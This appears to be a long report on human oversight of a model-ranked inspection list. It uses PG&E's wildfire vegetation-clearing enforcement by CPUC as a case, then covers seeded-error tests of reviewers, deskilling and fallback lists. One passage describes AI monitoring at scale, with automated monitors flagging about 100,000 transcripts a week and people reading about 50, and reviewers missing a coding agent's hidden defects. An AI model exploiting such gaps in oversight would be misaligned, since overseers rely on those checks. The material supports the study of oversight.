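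PG&E entered bankruptcy in 2019 after several catastrophic wildfires. Its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), approved its reorganisation in 2020 on condition that it accept a six-step enforcement process. The steps range from extra reporting duties to the possible loss of PG&E's right to operate. CPUC also required PG&E to use risk assessment to decide where to carry out "enhanced vegetation management", its programme of extra tree clearing in areas with a high fire threat.

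CPUC's *Audit Report on PG&E’s Implementation of their Enhanced Vegetation Management Program* (2021) describes how hard it was to find out which ranking PG&E was using. CPUC staff asked for the ranking in July 2020 and received a file about tree species. They asked again in September and received a ranking of 696 circuits, in a file dated February 2019. In October, they told PG&E that inspectors had found defects in vegetation clearing at two locations. PG&E replied in November that it had replaced the ranking with a newer one and that neither location was in the current plan, so there was "no defect". CPUC had not known that the newer ranking existed. It received a copy in December and a third ranking in January 2021.

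PG&E's account of the rankings also changed. On 10 November it said the September ranking had been for 2019 and didn't reflect the work planned for 2020. Two weeks later it said it had used the 2018 model behind that ranking to plan the 2020 work. In January it explained that the 2018 model was its only wildfire ranking, and that for 2020 it had added scores for other kinds of risk. PG&E later acknowledged it had answered CPUC's questions too narrowly and without enough context.

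The rankings differed widely. Miwuk 1701, the circuit ranked first in September, was 63rd in the other two rankings, and the circuit ranked second fell to 184th and 180th. Only four of September's top 20 were still in the top 20 in January. With a dated, frozen list, it would have taken at most a day to establish whether the two locations with defects were in the plan.

### Where the crews went

CPUC's *Resolution M-4852* (2021), which put PG&E into the first enforcement step in April 2021, compares the line that crews cleared in 2020 with the risk rankings. Crews cleared 1,878 miles on 161 circuits. Only 59 of those miles (3.2%) were on the 20 riskiest circuits in the September ranking, and 92 (4.9%) were on the 20 riskiest in the January ranking. The December ranking was similar to January's for the riskiest circuits.

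The top 20 circuits in September's ranking made up 2.9% of the 696 circuits and received about that share of the work. Assuming circuits of similar length, they would have received about the same share if crews had ignored the ranking. Many miles on these circuits were still uncleared at the end of the year, so crews had not run out of work there. CPUC found that among the 161 circuits where crews did work, the lower-risk ones received the most attention.

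PG&E had not self-reported the problem. The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group, argued that this alone justified moving PG&E to the second enforcement step. TURN also wanted PG&E to teach its managers not to put "paper compliance" with targets above reducing risk. CPUC kept PG&E in the first step but agreed to require more detail about how PG&E made its decisions.

### PG&E's three explanations

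The November 2022 draft of CPUC's *Resolution M-4864* summarises the reasons PG&E gave in its May 2021 corrective plan. One was that PG&E had started 2020 with a lot of unfinished work from 2019. It didn't finalise the 2020 plan until April, and by then crews had done much of the older work, which PG&E had not chosen purely by risk.

Second, the new ranking took a simple average of five scores, for wildfire, capacity, reliability, safety and the deliberate power cuts that PG&E uses to prevent fires. Averaging can hide an extreme wildfire score. A hypothetical circuit that scored 100 for wildfire and 20 for everything else would average 36 and rank below a circuit that scored 40 for everything. CPUC's auditors also thought that the safety scale ran in the opposite direction from the others. If so, a worse safety score would have moved a circuit down the list.

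Third, PG&E had aimed to do half of its clearing on the riskier half of its circuits. Crews who chose circuits at random would hit that target on average. In October 2020, PG&E had told CPUC's staff about a stricter plan to work on the top quarter of circuits.

The third explanation is the most convincing, because the target permitted almost exactly what happened. Carried-over work explains some of what happened in the early months, but crews still had most of the year left after April. The averaged score made the ranking poor, which could explain why crews worked on circuits with a low wildfire risk. But CPUC found that they also did less than 5% of their work on the top 20 circuits in the averaged ranking, so PG&E wasn't following that ranking either.

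### The corrective plan

CPUC required a plan with 14 elements and an update every 90 days. The table lists the elements most relevant to controlling a list.

| CPUC's requirement | What PG&E did |
|---|---|
| Describe the risk model and its data, and report changes made in the past 90 days or planned for the next 90 | Replaced several lists with one, and reported newer tree data from laser scans |
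| Explain how the list is made, changed and passed on to crews | Had a steering committee approve the list and every change, and kept minutes |
| Give a reason for any planned work on lower-risk lines | Cited carried-over jobs, permits and promises to communities, recent fires, and a data error |
| Have a senior officer verify the model, past work and planned work | Had its chief risk officer sign a statement |
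| Set milestones | Aimed for 210 miles by 1 June 2021, 850 by 1 September and 1,800 by the end of the year |

PG&E also switched to ranking circuit protection zones, which are stretches of line between two protective devices, by a combination of modelled wildfire risk and tree density. Its new target was to do 80% of the work in the riskiest 20% of zones. Choosing zones at random would put only about 20% of the work there, so this target was much harder to meet by chance than the old one.

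CPUC's first draft of the 2021 resolution would have required a senior officer to verify that PG&E cleared "the highest risk power lines first". PG&E asked for changes, and the version put to a vote required the officer to verify only that "a substantial majority" of the work went to the highest-risk zones first. The looser wording was sensible because a fallen tree or an expiring permit can be a good reason to work elsewhere, and the requirement to explain such work kept the wording from becoming a loophole.

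The chief risk officer's signature was probably the weakest control. He also chaired the committee that approved the list, so he was partly vouching for his own decisions. His statement about whether the crews knew the priorities rested on "information and my understanding". CPUC's own checks were more independent. Its staff sent 12 data requests, interviewed managers and contractors, visited PG&E's command centre for the programme and sat in on PG&E's daily scheduling meetings.

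### A circuit missing from the list

In the summer of 2021, PG&E's staff caught an error that would have remained if they had strictly followed the list. PG&E's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement Process Corrective Action Plan 90-Day Report* (2021) explains that the company merged several data sets to produce its ranking. One circuit appeared as "San Joaquin NO2 1103" in one set and "San Joaquin #2 1103" in the others. Because the names didn't match, the calculation gave the circuit no miles left to clear. One of its zones, with 67 miles of work to do, ranked 2,765 instead of 40.

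PG&E's operations group reviewed the list and noticed that the San Joaquin circuits were missing. They expected those circuits near the top, based on their field experience and their understanding of the model. The data team then found the mismatch, and the steering committee approved adding the zone in July. A second zone should have ranked 104th instead of 2,751st, but the 2021 list covered only the top 100, so it stayed off.

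This is a rare documented case of people catching an omission error in a ranked list. They caught it because they had their own idea of what should be on it. PG&E then checked for other zones with the same fault and added a test to its review. The test flags areas with a high raw risk score where missing tree data could have lowered the rank. It would have flagged San Joaquin from the start.

### Other departures from the list

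By the end of June 2021, crews had cleared 595.5 miles, of which 83.1 (14%) were outside the approved list. Most of those miles were carried over from 2020 or came from an earlier version of the list. Only 27 of the 595.5 miles (4.5%) were outside the riskiest fifth of zones, so most of the unlisted work was still on risky lines. An operator needs both percentages to judge how far crews departed from the approved list and how much that shifted work to less risky lines.

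In slides for a November 2021 CPUC workshop, PG&E (2021) said it might also work outside the ranking to use an approved permit or keep a promise. It said it tracked fires and tree-related incidents as they happened so it could add the affected zones. It had already added five zones where vegetation had caught fire that year. All five were in the riskiest fifth but ranked too low to make the list.

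PG&E's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement Process Corrective Action Plan 90-Day Report* (2022) describes additions to the main 2022 list, which ran from rank 101 to rank 253. In May the committee added three zones where falling trees had recently caused outages or fires, including one ranked 1,522nd. In June it added nine more, ranked between 257th and 355th, because staff had observed dangerous conditions in areas hit by drought and recent fires. These additions resemble an engineer's override based on a fact the model lacks, but a committee approved them and the regulator could read the reasons.

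Crews also cleared 0.82 miles outside the planned area because the boundaries between zones aren't marked on the ground. An operator doesn't need a committee to handle this kind of deviation. PG&E simply reported the distance and the cause.

### What the 98% measures

PG&E cleared 1,983 miles in 2021, and 98% of them were in the riskiest fifth of zones. The share was higher in the first half of 2022.

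| Risk band of the zones | Miles cleared in 2021 | Miles cleared, January–June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% | 1,910 | 905.6 |
| 10–20% | 31 | 27.1 |
| 20–50% | 36 | 1.0 |
| Lower half | 7 | 0.2 |
| Total (before rounding) | 1,983 | 933.9 |

The 98% and the 4.9% from 2020 measure different things. The earlier figure is the share of work on the top 20 circuits, which made up about 3% of the September ranking, while the later one is the share in the top 20% of zones in a new ranking. The zone ranked 475th counts as part of the riskiest fifth even though the 2021 list ended at rank 100. If CPUC had measured the 2020 work by the riskiest fifth of circuits, the result would almost certainly have been higher than 4.9%. The improvement was still real, because 96% of the work would not have fallen in the riskiest tenth by chance.

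The table also counts only the miles that crews cleared. PG&E's 2022 report lists the work left in each zone. At the start of 2022, the 20 highest-ranked zones had about 121 miles still to clear. By the end of June, crews had cleared eight of those miles. About 24 more turned out to need no work, mostly because they had no overhead line. PG&E classed 71 miles as "constrained", and the remaining 18 were still pending.

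PG&E says such constraints can come from owners' refusals, permits and environmental restrictions. The 121 miles remained after the 2021 work, so they were probably the hardest to clear, and PG&E may have had no legal way to clear many of them that spring. But a reader who saw only that 99.9% of the work was in the riskiest fifth wouldn't know that most of the remaining work in the very riskiest zones had stalled. Somebody has to decide whether to go to court over a refusal or protect the line another way, and a report of completed miles doesn't prompt that decision.

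### Whether the fire risk fell

Following a ranking reduces risk only if the ranking is sound and the work is effective. Energy and Environmental Economics (E3), a consultancy that PG&E hired, reviewed the risk model and found it suitable for estimating the risk of fires caused by PG&E's equipment. But E3 observed that PG&E had not compared the model's results before and after the clearing. CPUC's safety staff found the same gap for the 2021 work. CPUC still accepted PG&E's description of the model as sufficient because its order required PG&E to describe the model and follow the ranking, not to show how much the risk had fallen.

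PG&E could have made the missing comparison fairly easily by running the same version of the model on each zone with tree data from before and after the work, then adding up the differences. That would have shown how much modelled risk each mile of clearing removed, and whether the top zones were worth their extra difficulty. It wouldn't have proved that fires became less likely, because the model's assumptions about trees would determine the result. To show that, PG&E would have had to compare fires along cleared lines with fires along similar uncleared lines over several seasons, since weather varies widely from year to year.

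An operator with an inspection list has an easier task because each visit produces a result. In the invented network, the operator can report both that crews made 82 of the 100 approved visits and how many defects they found. If adherence rises from 82% to 98% but crews find the same number of defects, the operator should question the ranking.

A strict adherence target can also discourage good overrides. Suppose an operator pays its managers a bonus if 98% of the 100 visits go to the model's top 100. The engineer's two additions, at ranks 104 and 640, use up the whole allowance. Adding a third visit in response to a technician's report would cost the managers their bonus, so they might well delay it until next year. Under PG&E's looser 80% target, nearly 400 of the 1,983 miles in 2021 could have been outside the riskiest fifth, but only 43 were. Perhaps there were few good reasons to go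 elsewhere, or perhaps staff avoided proposing lower-ranked work while the regulator was watching the percentage. The published figures don't show which.

The operator could measure adherence against the approved list, including approved changes, so that engineers who follow the procedure aren't penalised. Adherence would then be 100% even if the committee approved every request for a change, so the operator should also publish the number of changes, the reasons for them and the model's original ranks.

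### The end of the programme

On 1 December 2022, CPUC (2022) announced that PG&E had completed the corrective actions and could leave the first enforcement step. By then, PG&E had submitted six 90-day reports.

Few of the critics disputed that PG&E had done what CPUC ordered. In a letter that November, PG&E (2022) pointed out that even TURN and the Public Advocates Office, the state's consumer advocate, agreed on this. But both wanted CPUC to move PG&E to a higher step because of the large Dixie and Zogg wildfires and their concerns about the company's inspections and maintenance. Several counties and local groups complained about debris that crews left behind. PG&E replied that none of this was part of the original order. That was a fair procedural point, but it also shows how narrow a finding of adherence is, since a company can follow one list almost perfectly while people have serious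 doubts about the rest of its safety work.

Robert Johnston, a professor who commented on the draft, raised the problem of newer model versions. PG&E had a third version of its risk model by 2022, but crews were still working from a list based on the second. Keeping the old list made the work easy to audit, since everyone could see which zones came next, but it meant PG&E wasn't using its latest estimates of where fires were most likely. PG&E answered that it wouldn't need the new version for tree clearing because it planned to end the programme at the end of 2022. It was relying on other measures, including a plan to bury more than 10,000 miles of power lines. CPUC's confirmation that PG&E was following its list therefore came about a month before the work was due to end.

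## Testing the review and keeping engineers able to do it

Even if crews follow the approved list exactly, the engineer's approval makes the network safer only if the engineer has checked the list carefully. An operator can't tell this from a high approval rate (the share of listed assets that the engineer leaves unchanged), because a good model and an inattentive engineer both produce one. Suppose that four of the 100 assets on the invented network's list are there because of wrong records. A careful engineer removes those four and approves 96%, while an engineer who opens no files approves 100%. If next year's list has only one such mistake, the careful engineer will approve 99%.

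*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to keep humans in control while weakening their actual control. It suggests looking at the quality of overrides, the rate at which reviewers escalate cases, near-miss reports, and whether reviewers could actually change outcomes. An operator should collect all of this information, but it mostly reflects mistakes that somebody has already noticed.

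### How much time a review takes

The time available limits what an engineer can check.

| Time per asset | Time for 100 assets | What the engineer can do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50 minutes | Read each row of the list |
| 3 minutes | 5 hours | Open the latest report on each asset |
| 10 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes | Compare several records and phone some of the crews |

An operator that gives one engineer only an afternoon to review the list is choosing a quick reading, even if its procedures require a thorough one. In an eight-hour day, the engineer could review 100 assets by spending 15 minutes on each of 20 and two minutes on each of the other 80, a total of 7 hours 40 minutes. Some of the 20 should be chosen at random, because otherwise some kinds of asset might never get a thorough review.

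AI developers face an extreme version of this problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) argues that the volume of AI output forces reviewers either to approve it without proper scrutiny or to hand the review to more AI. It reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people read about 50.

A new model can also change how much review is needed, even if accuracy barely changes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Operators should therefore reconsider how much time they allow for review whenever they replace the model.

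### Planting known mistakes

An operator can find out what reviewers miss by adding known mistakes, called seeded errors, to a list and removing them before work is issued. These mistakes should resemble the ones the operator fears most.

| Seeded error | Example | What the engineer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | The list gives a worn bearing as the reason, but a crew replaced it last month | Remove the asset |
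| Wrong asset | A valve appears with another valve's leak history | Correct the record |
| Missing failure mode | A cable's score covers overheating, but a photo shows water in the joint | Have the crew test for water damage |
| Dangerous asset below the cut-off | A gas valve with a recent leak report drops from rank 20 to rank 300 | Put the asset back on the list |

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a protocol for testing AI systems' judgement in science that can also be used to test engineers' reviews. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified reference, introduces one known change, and records the time and the conditions. For an inspection list, the tester should be somebody who doesn't review it. They save the verified list and plant about five errors in a copy, with no more than one per asset. They leave the live database unchanged, so the engineer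 can find the evidence in the usual files.

The planner issues work orders only from the verified list. After the review, the tester reveals the seeded errors, and the engineer's genuine overrides go into the verified list. The gas valve returns to rank 20 whether or not the engineer noticed it was missing. If the engineer removed a sound asset to make room for the valve, that asset goes back on the list too. Before issuing the list, the planner's software compares it with the verified one and stops any change that has no override record.

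### Reading the result

Suppose the operator plants five errors in each of four lists, and the reviewers catch 13 of the 20.

| Seeded error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong asset | 5 | 4 |
| Missing failure mode | 5 | 3 |
| Dangerous asset below the cut-off | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 13 |

The reviewers caught 13 of 20 seeded errors, or 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 82%. The operator can tell that they miss a substantial share of errors, but not whether they catch more than half. If they caught 16 of the next 20, the improvement could easily be luck. With 80 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 54% to 75%.

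Five errors of each type are too few for firm comparisons, but the last row has an obvious explanation if engineers see only the top 100 assets. The operator could also show them every asset that has dropped off the list since the previous cycle.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between whether the relevant cues are accessible and whether the overseer notices them. The operator should check which of these failed each time an engineer misses an error. If the replacement report was on paper in another office, somebody needs to scan it, but a better filing system won't help an engineer who opened the report and missed the key line.

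Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for this test. In a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, also cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, participants were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

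The operator also has to count false alarms, which are objections to correct entries. Suppose two teams each catch 13 of 20 seeded errors, but one objects to 10 of 380 correct entries and the other to 190. The second team objects to half of the correct entries, and objecting to entries at random at that rate would catch about ten of the errors.

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well they tell wrong entries from sound ones) from their criterion (how much evidence they need before objecting). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested language models as reviewers, points out that accuracy alone can't distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises agreement rates on similar grounds. Sensitivity is usually written as

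*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The first team's *d*′ is about 2.3 and the second's is about 0.4, while pure guessing gives 0. The tester should check each objection before calling it a false alarm, because the engineer may have found a real mistake that nobody planted.

How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on the model. In simulations from *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when the AI is less accurate.

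### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports already run a test like this on a large scale. Threat image projection inserts stored images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-rays of real passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that real threats are so rare that screeners otherwise get little feedback, and that people are worse at detecting things they rarely see. The planted images therefore train screeners as well as test them. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before screening bags again if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

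Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images from a European airport where screeners had caught 88% of such images. After correcting for oversampling missed images, the researchers found that screeners considered 34% unrealistic. Sometimes the item lay at an odd angle or where no terrorist would hide it. Of the images projected onto loose items in trays, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those inside bags. Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. The score is still useful for comparing screeners, since those who catch more planted images also do better on a certification test.

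Seeded errors in an inspection list could have the same weakness if engineers recognised them by an odd date format. Real mistakes from past override records are the best models for new seeded errors.

An inspection list also offers far fewer chances to test people. The airport projected each threat image about 376 times a year on average, often enough to show which threats were hardest to find. An engineer might see five seeded errors a year. Someone who catches 80% of errors in the long run would catch three or fewer of five about 26% of the time, so some engineers would miss a personal pass mark through bad luck.

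### Objections to seeded errors

Engineers may resent being tested during their normal work. The operator can reduce this by telling them in advance that lists contain seeded errors, though not where, and by using the results to improve the review instead of disciplining anyone. Seeded errors could also damage trust in a good model, as a single wrong diagnosis did in Manzey's second experiment. Telling engineers afterwards which errors were seeded should keep them from blaming the model.

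Engineers might also game the test by warning each other, looking for traces of the tester's edits, or objecting to everything. Counting false alarms discourages blanket objections. Keeping the scores out of pay decisions removes much of the incentive for the other tricks, though probably not all of it.

The test also takes time. At 4.8 minutes per asset, five seeded errors add 24 minutes of work to an eight-hour review. If each error takes an hour to prepare, the tester needs 20 hours to prepare 20. A small operator might prefer to have a second engineer thoroughly review a sample of ten approved assets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of approvals to check for rubber-stamping. An audit involves no deception, but it detects inattention less reliably. If an inattentive engineer had approved all four wrong entries on a list of 100, an audit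 of ten would miss all four about two times in three.

The most serious risk is that a seeded error reaches the crews and a dangerous asset goes uninspected. The removal procedure makes this unlikely but not impossible. For assets whose failure could kill people, the operator could instead run a separate exercise with errors planted in a copy of an old list. Engineers would know it was a test and probably be more alert than usual, so their score would likely overstate how well they catch errors in routine reviews.

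No one seems to have published a trial of seeded errors with engineers who review maintenance lists, so an operator that tries seeded errors should treat the first year as a trial of the method too.

### Whether people lose unaided skill

Seeded errors test engineers only while they have the model's list, so they don't show whether the engineers could still choose which assets to inspect without it. The best evidence on that question comes from medicine.

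Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on screen during a colonoscopy. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the following months, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the software (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

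This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 and suggested that the extra workload might be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used the software and in 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference disappeared when the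 researchers adjusted for patient characteristics and other factors.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the software is gone. If so, the Polish result may reflect reduced attention more than lost ability. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are also compatible with a drop to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a substantial loss.

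Most trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy can't show whether the software weakens doctors' unaided skill, because they measure doctors only while they are using it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis, found that none of its trials tested doctors later without AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning and concluded that the evidence of harm doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

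There seem to be no comparable measurements of engineers or inspectors. Engineers may also differ from these doctors, who regularly worked without the software. If every cycle starts with the model's ranking, an engineer may go years without drawing up a list unaided, and new engineers may never learn how.

### The competence shadow

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues on theoretical grounds that AI can weaken engineers' reasoning during the review itself. The paper is about safety analysis, where engineers try to identify everything about a product that could cause harm. According to Siddique, having AI write the first draft has four effects. Engineers think mainly of hazards that fit the AI's categories, spend most of their effort checking what it found, and doubt hazards that only they have noticed. Managers see how quickly the AI works and give engineers less time.

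Siddique multiplies these effects together. In the paper's example, an engineer alone finds 85% of hazards and the AI finds 65%. The AI's framing leaves 80% of the possible hazards within the engineer's view, the engineer keeps 30% of their effort for independent searching, and they retain 70% of the hazards the AI missed. The product of these shares is 0.168. The engineer also has only 60% of the usual time, so the total share of hazards found is

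0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68

By this calculation, an engineer who reviews the AI's draft finds fewer hazards than one who works without it.

| Way of working | Hazards found in Siddique's example |
|---|---|
| AI drafts, one engineer reviews | 68% |
| AI does only clerical work | 84% |
| One engineer works without AI | 85% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their results | 88% |
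| One engineer drafts, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

None of these percentages were measured. Siddique cites automation bias experiments to support the mechanisms, but acknowledges that nobody has measured the input values in safety engineering and calls for studies that would. Multiplying the percentages is also an assumption, because someone who has little time to search independently may not lose a further fixed share of their findings to self-doubt.

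The two figures also aren't quite comparable, because the 88% assumes three engineers who share some blind spots with the AI, while the 90% assumes no shared blind spots. Siddique says that time pressure would affect the engineer's draft too, but leaves it out of the formula for the 90%. If the engineer had only 85% of the normal time, as the paper assumes for separate work, the 90% would fall to about 81%. The paper also states that reviewing an AI draft matches an unaided engineer once the AI finds 74% of hazards, but its formula gives 84%.

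The theory therefore justifies testing different ways of working, but not expecting particular gains. It also describes a plausible danger for inspection lists, which is that managers may cut the time for a review that turns up few changes, and the engineer then finds even fewer. An operator can guard against this by setting a minimum review time and repeating the seeded-error test before reducing that time.

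### Practising without the model

An operator can test an engineer's unaided judgement without any extra inspections. Before crews visit the 100 listed assets in the invented network, somebody picks 50 at random and gives the engineer their records without ranks or scores. The engineer chooses the 25 most likely to have a defect. If the 50 include 12 defective assets, a random choice would contain six of them on average and nine or more only about 5% of the time. An engineer who picks nine or more of them probably has real skill. One result is weak evidence, but a steady decline over several years would be a warning.

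Engineers should also periodically build a complete list for one district from the records alone. Ranking 50 preselected assets doesn't require them to search the rest of the network, which they would have to do if the model were unavailable.

Reviewers need to see the assets as well as the files. Siddique argues that engineers develop judgement by comparing their predictions with what happens. A reviewer could join crews on five visits per cycle and write down what they expect to find before each one. At least one visit should be to a randomly chosen low-ranked asset, so the reviewer also sees equipment the model rates as healthy.

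Rotating reviewers keeps these skills from depending on one person. If two engineers alternate between reviewing the list and working in the field, each remembers fewer of last year's ranks and brings recent site experience to the review. The operator loses some continuity, so the outgoing reviewer should explain any open deferrals and recurring data problems to the next one. Past seeded errors make good training cases for newcomers.

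### A fallback list and signs for withdrawal

An engineer can't realistically reject a model if crews would then have nothing to do. The operator therefore needs a fallback list that uses no model scores, in line with Tan's advice to decide in advance what happens when AI output fails its checks. Legally required inspections come first, then unresolved reports from crews, then the assets with the most past failures. In Syracuse, ranking by past breaks gave about three-quarters of the model's yield, so a simple rule can be a tolerable temporary substitute. The planner should update the fallback list every cycle and keep a copy that works without the model's data feed.

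The operator should agree in advance which signs would justify withdrawing the model, because people using a model may not notice that it has become unreliable. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when independent researchers tested it and found a problem that routine use had not revealed. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would have scored the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

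| Sign in the invented network | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| A data feed fails, or many more assets than usual have no score | Use the fallback list until somebody repairs the data |
| Crews find 15 or fewer defects in 100 listed assets instead of about 24 | Investigate before issuing another list |
| Crews find two defects in ten random low-ranked assets | Suspend the model for that type of asset and inspect more of them |
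| The fallback rule does as well as the model for several cycles | Consider using the simpler rule permanently |

If the model were working as before, chance would produce 15 or fewer defects only about 2% of the time, and two defects in the low-rank sample about 0.3% of the time. But yield can also fall because crews have already repaired most of the bad assets. To tell the difference, the operator could have crews inspect a few assets that only the fallback rule ranks highly, and compare the yield with that from assets that only the model ranks highly. If both yields have fallen, the network has probably improved.

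If reviewers miss many seeded errors, the operator has reason to change the review, but not necessarily to withdraw the model. The model's list can be excellent even when nobody checks it properly, and in that case the operator should give reviewers more time or fewer assets to check.

A named engineer should be able to suspend the model immediately, without the model owner's agreement. Restoring it can take longer, and should require an explanation of the fault and a successful test on recent inspection results. Operators should also practise switching to the fallback list, for example by planning one district's work from it for a month each year. That would show whether the planner can still find the list and whether crews can work from it.
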